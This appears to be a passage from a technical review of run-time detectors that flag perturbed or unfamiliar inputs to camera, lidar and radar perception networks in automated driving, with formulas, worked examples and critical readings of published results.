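An image that uses all 256 grey levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. If fog reduces the image to 64 equally used levels, the entropy drops to 6 bits.

Dario and colleagues compute the four properties for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each property. They use quantiles of each distribution as limits, for example to mark off the most extreme 1% of values. The detector raises an alarm if any of an image's four values is outside its limits, so an engineer can see which property caused the alarm. The check takes only a few operations per pixel.

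Such limits should detect perturbations that change the whole image, such as darkness, dense fog or strong noise. They are likely to miss a splash of mud covering 2% of the lens, because it barely changes an average over all pixels. A single property can also be a weak signal. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), entropy alone had an AUROC of at most 0.60 on a mixture of perturbations, even at the highest severity.

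False alarms are also a problem, as Dario and colleagues' detector rejected 19% of the unperturbed test images. If the limits cut off 1% at each end for each of four properties, they can reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data. The training images showed 22 runways and the test images 79 different ones, so the limits probably reflect the scenery around those 22 runways as well as image quality.

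### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Developers train it on normal images only, in the hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. For an image with N pixels xᵢ and reconstructed pixels x̂ᵢ, the score is

R = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

This requires running a second network on each frame, but it can be much smaller than the perception network. Noise and dead pixels should raise the error, because the code is too short to store random detail.

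Fog and blur can instead lower the reconstruction error. Autoencoders usually reproduce large shapes well and lose fine texture, so most of the error on a clear image comes from texture. In the earlier fog example, an object thirty metres away kept 41% of its contrast. If the autoencoder loses the same texture as it would in clear air, the squared error there falls to 0.41², or 17% of its clear-air value. The foggy image then appears more normal than a clear one, and a detector with only an upper threshold would accept it. A second threshold for unusually low errors would help, although it could also flag a clear image of an empty road under a grey sky, which has little texture.

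A detector can also use the short code as a description of the image and compare it with the codes of the training images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with autoencoders trained on street scenes, and every version accepted more than half of the OOD images. Descriptions from larger models worked much better.

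### Density models on pretrained features

Keser and colleagues use vision models that others had trained on very large image collections. Each model turns an image into a feature vector f, a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers that describes the image's content and appearance. The detector learns where the vectors of its training images lie, then scores a new image by how close its vector is to them or how densely they surround it.

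The cheapest score compares f with the average training vector f̄, by the cosine of the angle between the two:

s = (f · f̄) / (‖f‖ · ‖f̄‖)

A single average describes varied training data poorly. If half the images show day and half show night, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be no images at all. A Gaussian mixture model represents the data as K bell-shaped clusters, with centres μₖ, covariance matrices Σₖ and weights πₖ, and computes

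s = log Σₖ πₖ · N(f | μₖ, Σₖ)

where N is the density of the normal distribution. A normalizing flow can fit more irregular shapes. It is an invertible network g that reshapes the cloud of training vectors into one standard bell curve, and its score is

s = log N(g(f) | 0, I) + log |det J(f)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant measures how much g stretches the space around f. Without this term, a flow could give every image a high score by shrinking all vectors towards the centre. All three scores are high for familiar images, so the detector raises an alarm when the score falls below the threshold.

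These detectors respond to both covariate and semantic shifts. They need no access to the perception network, which helps if a supplier keeps that network secret. They do not indicate which kind of shift occurred or whether it matters, so a clear view of an unfamiliar city could trigger an alarm. Mild perturbations are harder to detect. The combination that did best overall in Keser and colleagues' tests accepted 36% of images with light simulated fog, but none with dense fog.

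Running the large model takes most of the computation. On a data-centre graphics processor, the models handled between 16 and 64 images per second. The slowest model, which produced the best results, could check only about every second frame from a camera that takes 30 per second.

### Degradation manifolds

General-purpose features mix information about an image's content and its quality. Becker and colleagues train features that encode only the image's degradation. Their detector takes activations from several layers of the perception network, and a small added network condenses them into a vector z of length 1. The detector therefore evaluates the image, but it is not independent of the perception network because it uses that network's layers.

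Training the added network takes three steps, repeated over many images:

1. Apply the same random sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by noise and compression, to two different photographs.
2. Adjust the added network so that the vectors of these two images move closer together, and those of differently degraded images move apart.
3. Crop the central half of each degraded image, enlarge it to full size, and treat it as a separate degradation. The enlarged image shows similar content at lower resolution, so the network has to learn small differences in sharpness.

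The two photographs in a pair share their degradation but not their content, which forces the network to encode the degradation. The resulting arrangement of vectors is the "degradation manifold". Clean images form a cluster in it, and if μ is the average vector of that cluster, the score is

S = 1 − z · μ

The score is 0 for an image whose vector points in the same direction as μ, and rises as the angle between them grows. Computing the score added 0.67 milliseconds to the perception network's 4.87. The perception network stays unchanged, but a different camera may require a new threshold, and a different perception network may require retraining the added network.

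On everyday photographs with a mixture of perturbations, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.89 at the lowest severity to 0.97 at the highest. With a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, it missed 26% of the mildly degraded images and 9% of the most degraded ones. A plain classifier trained on the same layers to separate clean from degraded images reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the lowest severity and 0.90 at the highest, so a simpler method achieves much of the benefit.

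The results differ greatly between perturbations. The table shows the AUROC for some of them. Darkening comes from a different benchmark with its own severity scale.

| Perturbation | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JPEG compression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Snow | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Spatter on the lens | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
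| Darkening | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The detector is no better than chance at recognising mild and moderate darkening. This might be harmless if darkening also has little effect on the perception network. Across 24 perturbations at five severities, the ones that were easier to detect generally caused larger losses in average precision (rank correlation 0.85). But an AUROC near 1 at every severity doesn't indicate how much harm a perturbation does. The average score also tended to fall as Gaussian noise grew stronger, so an engineer can't assume that a higher threshold will restrict the alarm to harmful noise.

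Real weather was harder to detect than simulated weather. The AUROC for real dense fog was 0.77 on one driving dataset and 0.91 on another. Adding simulated weather to the training raised these figures to 0.82 and 0.97. Part of the gap between real and simulated weather is probably because the simulated test uses the same photographs with and without fog, whereas real clear and foggy recordings also differ in their scenes.

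### Distances and boxes inside the perception network

Other detectors use the perception network's activations as they are, without training new features. They typically average each activation map over the image, which gives one feature vector z per frame, and compare it with the vectors from the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this using the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training vectors:

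D = √((z − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (z − μ))

It measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary, and to how they vary together. As an example with two features, suppose that one responds to outlines and the other to texture. Both have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.8:

μ = (5, 5), Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1], Σ⁻¹ = 2.78 · [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

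Frame A has the features (7, 7), so it differs from the mean by (2, 2). Frame B has the features (6, 4) and differs by (1, −1). Then

D²(A) = 2.78 · (4 − 6.4 + 4) = 4.4, so D(A) = 2.1

D²(B) = 2.78 · (1 + 1.6 + 1) = 10, so D(B) = 3.2

A is 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, and B is only 1.4. But A has more of both features, as a detailed scene normally would, while B has strong outlines and little texture, which is rare in the training data. If the training vectors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them have a Mahalanobis distance below 2.45, so a threshold there accepts A and rejects B.

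A real network has hundreds or thousands of features. With 1,000 features, computing the distance takes about a million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the network's own computation. The method assumes that the training vectors form one cloud, so it can fail if they form several. For example, if the only feature is near 0 in the half of the training images taken by day and near 10 in the half taken at night, its mean is about 5. An input with a value of 5 then gets a distance close to zero, although no training image is close to it.

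Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this assumption by storing the training vectors and measuring the distance from z to the k-th closest one, z₍ₖ₎:

Dₖ = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

In the day-and-night example, this distance is about 5, which would raise an alarm. Zimmermann and colleagues test this method with the fifth neighbour. The method needs more memory and computation than the Mahalanobis distance. For 64,000 training images with 1,280 features each, the stored vectors take up about 330 megabytes, and comparing a frame with all of them takes about 82 million multiplications.

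Box abstraction uses limits on each feature instead of distances. It sorts the training vectors into clusters and draws a box around each, from the lowest to the highest value of every feature. An input outside all the boxes raises an alarm. This check takes only two comparisons per feature for each box, and the rule is easy to inspect. But a box doesn't capture how features vary together. If the training data above span a box from 2 to 8 in both features, frame B is well inside it and raises no alarm. Using more, smaller boxes would fit the data more closely but also reject more normal inputs.

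Dario and colleagues apply box abstraction to the last layer before the output and build the boxes only from correct detections, so the boxes describe the network when it works well. However, the method checks the vectors that belong to detected objects, so it may have nothing to check if the network misses a runway completely.

*SAFE*, a 2023 method by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, shares this limitation. It takes the features inside each predicted box from four layers of the perception network and trains a small classifier to distinguish normal objects from slightly altered copies. It makes the copies by changing every pixel a little in the direction that most increases the network's error. It uses layers that rescale their activations with statistics from the training data, because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce unusually large values there. On one dataset, the method accepted 17.7%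 of detections on images of unknown classes, compared with 48.3% for the best earlier method. This result is for semantic shift and does not show how well the classifier would recognise fog or a dirty lens.

For sensor perturbations, the choice of layer matters a lot. Becker and colleagues averaged the ordinary activations of a perception network and compared them with those from clean images. At the highest severity, the AUROC was 0.65 with the last layer of the network's main part and 0.80 with six layers from different depths. This result is plausible because training teaches a network to recognise a pedestrian despite noise or blur, and a network that learns this well removes much of the evidence of the perturbation before the last layer.

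### Scores from the network's predictions

The last place to read the signal is the output. For each object, a typical network computes one number fⱼ per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The maximum softmax score is the highest of these probabilities:

p = maxⱼ exp(fⱼ) / Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The energy score uses the same logits but doesn't divide by their sum:

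E = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

A low p or a high E counts as abnormal. Three sets of logits show how the two scores differ:

| Logits for three classes | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | −2.2 |
| 5, 3, 3 | 0.79 | −5.2 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | −4.0 |

The first two rows have the same maximum softmax because only the differences between logits affect it. The energy is lower in the second row because all the logits are larger. Energy can therefore reveal an input that matches no class well, provided such inputs produce small logits. The third row doubles the logits of the first row and shows a weakness of both scores. If noise makes the network's activations larger without changing their pattern, the input looks more familiar by either score.

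Both scores require almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed the logits. A detector for whole frames has to combine the scores of several objects, but a missed object may have no score. When Becker and colleagues combined the confidence scores of three detections per image, the best version's AUROC was 0.53 at the lowest severity and only 0.78 at the highest.

Ensembles measure uncertainty by comparing several networks, which developers train on the same task from different random starting points. If network m of M gives a pedestrian the probability pₘ, and the average is p̄, one measure of disagreement is the variance

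V = (1/M) · Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

Five networks that give an object probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same average as five that all give 0.6, but their variance is 0.14 instead of zero. The variance thus distinguishes an object on which the networks' outputs differ from one to which they all assign a moderate probability. An ensemble can also flag some missed objects, such as a pedestrian that at least one network detects and the others miss. However, it requires running five networks instead of one. Networks trained on the same data also tend to have the same gaps, so in dense fog they may all fail to detect anything on the road.

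### Cascaded early rejection

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Halt the Hallucination*, argue that a deep network should not process a corrupted signal because it may classify the noise as a meaningful object. Their image classifier, trained on photographs of subjects such as animals and vehicles, assigned handwritten digits to those classes with high confidence. They therefore use a sequence of detection checks called cascaded early rejection. The first checks the signal, a later one checks the meaning, and the classifier finishes processing the image only if it passes both.

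The signal check looks for an unusual amount of fine detail using the Laplacian, a filter that compares each point with its neighbours. In its common form, it multiplies the value at a point by four and subtracts the values above, below, left and right. In an image of an evenly grey wall, the result is zero. If the wall has a brightness of 0.5 and one dead pixel shows up black, the result is −2 at that pixel and 0.5 at each of its four neighbours.

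Peng and colleagues apply the filter to the network's first activation maps, not to the pixels. For each map z꜀, they average the size of the result over all positions, take the logarithm, and then average over the K maps with the strongest response:

S₁ = (1/K) · Σ log(mean |L ∗ z꜀| + ε)

Here L is the filter and ε is a small constant. Using only the strongest maps prevents the many unaffected ones from diluting the anomaly. The image passes if S₁ is within the range for normal images, so it can be rejected for too little detail as well as too much.

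The second check uses activations from the middle of the network. It is a form of the energy score that removes the effect of their size:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(κⱼ · (z · μⱼ) / ‖z‖)

where μⱼ is the typical direction of class j and κⱼ a factor that reflects how tightly its training images cluster around it. Dividing by ‖z‖ means that doubling all activations leaves the score unchanged, which corrects the weakness in the third row of the table above.

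Peng and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, and simulated three kinds of fault. The table gives the FPR95, which here is the share of faulty images accepted.

| Simulated fault | Energy score | Cascaded early rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure (dead pixels, stripes) | 40.1% | 3.3% |
| Environment (fog, low exposure) | 66.8% | 5.8% |
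| Transmission (compression, noisy patches) | 78.5% | 28.3% |

The improvement is large but may not carry over to a vehicle's camera, because the signal check averages over the whole image. The dead pixel in the example adds a total of 4, which raises the average by about 0.004 in a 32×32 image but by only 0.000002 in a 1920×1080 image, far too little to distinguish from the normal variation between scenes. Many dead pixels or stripes across the whole image would still be detectable. Dividing the image into small tiles and checking each one might restore the sensitivity to single pixels, but would create more opportunities for false alarms.

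The method is also much better at recognising faulty signals than unfamiliar content of normal quality. It wrongly accepted 71% of a set of photographs of places, slightly more than the best competing method did.

Early rejection also saved 18% to 32% of computation in Peng and colleagues' tests, depending on which existing detector they combined it with. A car would save much less because nearly all its frames are normal and must go through the full network as well as every check. For a car, the more relevant benefit is that the first alarm arrives before the network has finished.

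### Predicting missed objects

Unlike the detectors described so far, knowledge-guided failure prediction learns from the perception network's mistakes. It estimates whether an object-detection network has missed a person. To train it, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the network on about 64,000 photographs in which the positions of all people were known. They labelled an image unsafe if at least one person had no matching box, and safe otherwise, then trained the failure predictor on these labels.

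The predictor compares two descriptions of the image. The first comes from the activations of the object-detection network at three scales, for small, medium and large objects. The second comes from DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without labels. Two small encoders turn these descriptions into vectors e₁ and e₂ of 64 numbers each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

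s = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ · ‖e₂‖)

Training makes the vectors point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. A low score therefore suggests that the network has missed something captured in DINO's description. Since the score covers the whole image, it can trigger an alarm even if the list of objects is empty.

With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%, the object-detection network found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. With the nearest-neighbour distance and two other detectors that learned only from safe images, it found at most 65.5%, barely more than with every image accepted. In familiar photographs, the network may miss people because of their size or because they are partly hidden, even if the image as a whole doesn't look unusual.

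The advantage shrinks on unfamiliar images. In real rain, snow and fog, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On average across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including sketches and cartoons, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for these images too, which contradicts its results. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold from the familiar images, so the false alarm rate on unfamiliar ones may not be 5%.

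They give a geometric reason to expect the predictor to raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs. Two random vectors with 64 entries are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√64, or 0.125, so it has practically no chance of exceeding the threshold of 0.843. The predictor would therefore raise an alarm by default if an unfamiliar image made both descriptions random, but real images do not do this. The network found only 19% of the people in the cartoons that the predictor accepted, so many unsafe cartoons evidently still received a high score.

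It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from DINO and how much from training on the network's failures. A predictor that used the same labels but only DINO's description reached 69.1%. The published comparison does not include a predictor that used those labels with only the object-detection network's activations, although it would need less computation. Running DINO alongside the object-detection network adds considerable delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure. Keser and colleagues' speed tests suggest that a DINO model of similar size takes about 20 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor. Checking only some frames would reduce the computation but could delay the alarm.

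### Independence and closeness to errors

A detector that reads the perception network can use signs of error that the image alone does not contain, but a perturbation that disrupts the network can also disrupt those signs. An image-only detector avoids this problem but has no information about whether the network can handle the image. Dario and colleagues' runway experiment shows both effects, because they tested their image statistics and box abstraction with the same network and images. The percentages below follow from their results.

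| Test images | Network wrong | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: correct outputs rejected | Boxes: errors caught | Boxes: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Fog, strongest level | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Noise, mildest level | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Noise, strongest level | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
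| Frosted-glass blur, middle level | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

On unperturbed images, the boxes catch the same share of errors as the image statistics, with fewer than half as many false alarms. The image statistics reject nearly the same share of correct outputs as of wrong ones, which is hardly better than rejecting images at random. Since most outputs are correct, nearly four in five of the images they reject are false alarms.

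The image-statistics detector catches nearly all the errors in fog and noise, but only because it rejects nearly all the images. The network was still right on 68% of images with the mildest noise, and the detector discarded almost all of these correct results. Whether this is acceptable depends on how common the perturbation is. If strong fog affects 1% of frames, the correct outputs rejected in fog amount to 0.7% of all frames, while those rejected in normal conditions amount to about 15%, a far greater loss.

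The boxes fail in a more worrying way in noise, where they catch a smaller share of errors as the noise increases and reject correct outputs more often than wrong ones. One likely reason is that the network misses the runway in many noisy images, so there is no detection to check and the image passes. When the network does find the runway, the noise has pushed the activations out of the boxes. An alarm from this detector in heavy noise would be weak evidence that the output is correct.

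The frosted-glass blur shows the risk of relying on image statistics alone. The detector rejected 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for unperturbed images, although the network's error rate had almost doubled. The blur evidently left brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual limits.

These results come from two simple detectors, one small network and synthetic images, and other thresholds would change the percentages. Better detectors of either kind exist, but they have the same underlying problem. The degradation manifold, for example, responds to noise far more reliably than the boxes do, but it also separates degraded images from clean ones almost perfectly at the mildest level, where many outputs may still be correct. Keser and colleagues' image-only detector gives some information about errors. When they kept only the quarter of a set of Indian street scenes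 that most resembled the German training data, a segmentation network's accuracy score rose from 43.6 to 49.4.

The two kinds of detector catch largely different errors, so it is natural to combine them. On the unperturbed runway images, image statistics and boxes each caught 20% of the errors, and together they caught 35%. The combination also rejected 25% of the correct outputs, so it keeps most of the false alarms of both. Dario and colleagues recommend running the image check first, so that the second detector is used only on images for which its activations are still meaningful.

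Even an image-only detector, which works independently of the network, relies on the same camera. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the last good frame, the image statistics and activations stay normal and the network's predictions stay confident. Comparing consecutive frames can reveal this fault while the car is moving, and so can a second sensor.

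## How detectors for lidar and radar work, and checks between sensors

An image has a value at every pixel, so its contrast or entropy means the same in every frame, but a lidar point cloud is a list of points whose number and spacing change with the scene. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, say that incomplete scans, irregular sampling and varying density make it harder to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in such data. The same pedestrian returns far fewer points at ninety metres than at thirty, and a detector has to treat both as normal. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that every method it compares gets worse at finding unfamiliar objects as their distance increases, and that data from a lidar with fewer beams is particularly difficult.

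Many perception networks sort lidar points into a grid seen from above and process it like an image. Most of the grid's cells are empty, which can make a method designed for camera networks useless. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) considered a method that sets a camera network's weakest activations to zero and looks for signs of error in the rest. Far fewer than 1% of the activations in their lidar networks were already above zero, so setting the weakest ones to zero would have changed almost nothing.

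Radar data take several forms, depending on how far the radar has processed them. Kulkarni and Reddy (2026), in *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, describe the usual processing steps in a car radar. The radar first computes a range-Doppler image, in which each cell holds the echo strength at one distance and one speed. It then compares the signals from several antennas to add the angle, producing a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Finally, it keeps only the cells that stand out from their surroundings, as a list of points. A detector built for range-Doppler images cannot process this list, which no longer contains the noise floor or the shape of the echoes.

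### Point counts and intensities in lidar

The simplest lidar detectors count points. Suppose a beam aimed at the road sends 1,000 pulses per rotation and normally receives 950 echoes, with a standard deviation of 20 between frames. A threshold four standard deviations below the mean is 870 echoes. The detector then raises an alarm if the beam fails or if mud covers a tenth of the lidar's window, which leaves about 855 echoes. A count is much less useful for a beam aimed above the horizon, because it receives many echoes between tall buildings and hardly any in open country.

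The number of lidar points can also stay normal in fog, which may dim points or move them towards the sensor without removing any. A detector can recognise dimmed points by comparing their intensity with the usual values at the same distance. It can recognise backscatter, which is light reflected by the fog itself, by counting the points in the air just in front of the sensor.

*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) combines the spatial distribution and intensities of the points into one quality score, which requires no labels or training. In public-road recordings from several types of lidar, the score identified anomalous frames with different causes. The paper lists rain, fog, dust and failed components inside the lidar as typical causes.

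### Scores for unfamiliar lidar objects

Other lidar detectors score each object that the perception network has found. An early study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), defines OOD relative to the training examples of cars, pedestrians and cyclists alone. A network that detects these objects also learns a background class for everything it should ignore. If that class were included, the classes would cover every possible object and, strictly speaking, nothing would be OOD.

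They used PointPillars, a network that divides the point cloud into vertical columns. For each predicted box, they took the feature vector at the box's place in the grid and scored it with methods from camera work, such as the Mahalanobis distance and a normalizing flow. They also tested the maximum softmax score. To create test cases, they inserted the points of unfamiliar objects into scenes from KITTI, keeping each object at its original distance from the sensor so that its point density stayed realistic. They used an object only if the network mistook it for one of the three classes with a confidence above 0.3. The network classified one bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86.

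The table gives the AUROC for each kind of object.

| Inserted objects | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated objects | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Objects that KITTI marks as "ignored" | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bike racks, plants and signs mistaken for pedestrians | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Unusual vehicles, such as diggers | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

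Each method is best for at least one kind of object, which the overall figures don't show. The flow and the softmax score are equally good on average, but the flow is the better choice for an engineer who mainly wants to avoid braking for bike racks.

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, compare lidar objects with descriptions in words. They use the text half of CLIP, a model that represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space. A small added network learns to convert the lidar features v of an object into the vector t of a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." In operation, the score is

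s = ‖v‖ · maxᵢ cos(v, tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the stored vector for class i. A low score means that the object matches no known class well. The factor ‖v‖ helps because unknown objects tend to produce shorter vectors.

Kösel and colleagues tested ALOOD on nuScenes, with nine classes that the perception network had not learned. For two versions of the network CenterPoint, ALOOD's AUROC was 0.90 and 0.91, and it accepted 37% and 39% of the unknown objects at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones. The plain softmax score had almost the same AUROC, 0.89 and 0.90, but accepted 45% and 46% of the unknown objects. Because unknown objects were rare, only 22% to 25% of ALOOD's alarms concerned one, averaged over all levels of recall.

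Both studies tested semantic shift, so they do not show how the scores respond to fog or lost beams. Fog might shorten the vector of an ordinary pedestrian by removing points, and the detector would then raise an alarm. If the fog removes so many points that the network no longer predicts a box, the detector has no object to score.

### Monitors for missed lidar objects

Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor for this second problem. They ran PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes, and labelled a frame as an error if the network missed any object. They then trained a second network to predict this label from the first network's activations. To find the most informative layer, they compared the grid that enters the main part of the perception network with a middle layer and the last layer of that part. The table also shows the monitor's run time on a graphics processor.

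| Input to the monitor | AUROC on KITTI | AUROC on nuScenes | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input grid | 0.84 | 0.92 | 11.5 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.84 | 0.93 | 2.0 ms |
| Last layer | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.8 ms |
| All three | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.0 ms |

The early layers work better, probably because their finer resolution preserves small groups of points that later layers merge. The middle layer gives nearly all of this advantage and takes little longer than the last one. A method from camera research that summarises the last layer by its mean, maximum and standard deviation reached only 0.60 and 0.73.

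However, the label makes these figures less useful than they seem. A follow-up study, *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024), reports that 98% of the nuScenes frames contain at least one missed object, so a perfect monitor would raise an alarm on almost every frame. Part of the reason is that an object counts as missed unless the predicted box and the true box share at least 70% of their combined volume. For a pedestrian's box 60 centimetres wide, a sideways error of 11 centimetres is enough to count as a miss.

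The follow-up study considers only objects in an ellipse around the car, from 20 metres behind it to 30 metres ahead and 10 metres to each side. This reduced the share of error frames from 98% to 75% on nuScenes and from 63% to 33% on KITTI. The best AUROC was 0.81 on nuScenes and 0.83 on KITTI. Removing the points outside the ellipse before computing the activations helped on nuScenes, but on KITTI the monitor did better with the full point cloud.

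*TRIM*, from the same group, narrows the area to a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, and counts an object as found if a predicted box of the same class is within three metres. By this definition, about 15% of the test frames contain a miss. For each activation map, the monitor computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network processes these statistics for the last four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704.

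With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, *TRIM* also flagged 76% of the frames without one. It would flag about 4,740 of the 6,019 test frames, and only 18% of those alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. The paper therefore recommends the monitor as one signal among several. The highest confidence score in a frame did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.44, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of a high score.

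These three studies used ordinary recordings without added perturbations, and Yatbaz and colleagues leave studying the effect of a shift in the data to future work. Of the lidar methods described here, only the quality score was designed for perturbations.

### Interference and blockage in radar signals

If the radar provides its raw signal, a detector can compare the strongest echo with the background noise. Suppose an echo is normally 30 decibels above the noise. Interference that raises the noise by 8 decibels reduces this ratio to 22 decibels. Mud that weakens the signal by 4 decibels on the way out and 4 on the way back also reduces it to 22. To distinguish the two, the detector has to measure the noise separately, because only interference raises it noticeably.

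Blockage is harder to recognise than interference, because a clean radar also receives weak echoes on an empty road. The detector needs a reference, such as the usual strength of echoes from the road surface or from vehicles that the lidar has located. A radar aimed at the ground avoids this problem because it always receives an echo. Railways use such radars to measure train speed, and *Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment* (Stelzer, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for one of these radars.

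The echo from the track bed shifts in frequency by

f = 2 · v · f₀ · cos θ / c

where v is the train's speed, f₀ the radar's frequency, θ the angle of the beam to the ground and c the speed of light. For their radar, with f₀ = 24 GHz and θ = 37°, a train at 20 metres per second produces a peak near 2,560 Hz. One network estimates the speed v̂ from the spectrum. A second network learns what the spectrum should look like at each speed v, as an expected level μₖ(v) and a variance σₖ²(v) for each frequency k. If yₖ is the measured level on a logarithmic scale, the mismatch is

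J(v) = Σ wₖ · [(yₖ − μₖ(v))² / σₖ²(v) + log σₖ²(v)] / (2 · Σ wₖ)

The weights wₖ give strong frequencies more influence. Stelzer and colleagues derive three scores from J:

- The spectral anomaly score is the lowest J over all speeds. If it is high, the spectrum fits no speed, so something has disturbed the signal.
- The conditional anomaly score is J(v̂). If it is high while the spectral score is low, the spectrum looks normal, but for a different speed from the estimated one.
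- The velocity disagreement is the difference between v̂ and the speed with the lowest J.

For example, suppose interference adds a peak near 3,830 Hz, which corresponds to 30 metres per second. If the first network bases its estimate on this peak while the rest of the spectrum still fits 20 metres per second, the disagreement is 10 metres per second.

The recordings contained only normal operation, so Stelzer and colleagues added five types of synthetic anomaly. In most conditions, the two anomaly scores did better than simpler measures such as the peak-to-noise ratio and the entropy of the spectrum. For extra peaks and local distortions, the velocity disagreement correlated above 0.99 with the actual speed error. This means the speed with the lowest J usually stayed close to the true speed while the first network's estimate went wrong. A disturbance that shifted both networks' estimates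 equally would leave the disagreement near zero.

The method does not transfer directly to a car's forward radar. The track bed produces one typical spectrum for each speed, but a street's spectrum also depends on which objects are present.

Kulkarni and Reddy's networks for automotive radar estimate an object's direction and a concentration κ, which is high when the estimate is precise. When κ is high, the standard deviation is about 1/√κ radians, so κ = 100 means an uncertainty of 5.7 degrees, or three metres to the side at a distance of thirty metres. They tested whether the uncertainty rises when receiver channels are missing or the signal is noisy. An ensemble of such networks responded more strongly to severe perturbations than a single network trained to predict its own uncertainty, but the single network ranked the inputs slightly better. Missing channels resemble a failed antenna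 element, but neither this study nor the one by Stelzer and colleagues tested recorded interference or a dirty radar cover.

### Reconstruction-based detectors for short-range radar

Most other OOD detectors for radar come from indoor sensing. In *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) trained an autoencoder on range-Doppler images of walking people and tested whether it could recognise other moving objects, such as fans and robot vacuum cleaners, as OOD. They cut each image into four patches and reconstructed each one separately so that the network would learn local detail. An energy score computed from the compressed codes of the four patches, without using the reconstruction, performed best, with an AUROC of 0.907. The part of the network that produces these codes takes up only 641 kilobytes.

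Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *MCROOD*, extended the task to people who sit, stand or walk. The detector works in four steps:

1. Add up 50 consecutive range-Doppler images, which cover 2.5 seconds, so that the small movements of breathing become visible.
2. Compress the sum into a code with one shared encoder.
3. Rebuild the image from the code with three decoders, one for each activity.
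4. Raise an alarm if all three reconstruction errors exceed their thresholds.

Kahya and colleagues recorded four people in 16 rooms, at distances of one to five metres, and reserved six of the rooms for testing. The table shows how well the detector distinguished each activity from moving objects.

| Activity | AUROC | OOD inputs accepted (FPR95) | AUROC with single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 0.975 | 13% | 0.13 |
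| Standing | 0.921 | 51% | 0.21 |
| Walking | 0.966 | 14% | 0.89 |

The detector has an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for standing people it still accepts half of the moving objects as normal. Without the summation, the AUROC for sitting and standing people is far below 0.5, which means the detector usually scores fans and curtains as more normal than people.

The summation would not work in a moving car. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, so every object moves through many cells of the image. The detector also relies on a filter that removes stationary objects, but from a moving car the whole street appears to move.

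*HOOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) reports that *MCROOD* tended to classify a scene as OOD when a person and a moving object appeared together, because the object's echo dominated. This would matter on the road, where a scene usually contains several moving objects at once. The paper's new detector, trained on such mixed scenes, reached an average AUROC of 0.944, but it adds up images over ten seconds.

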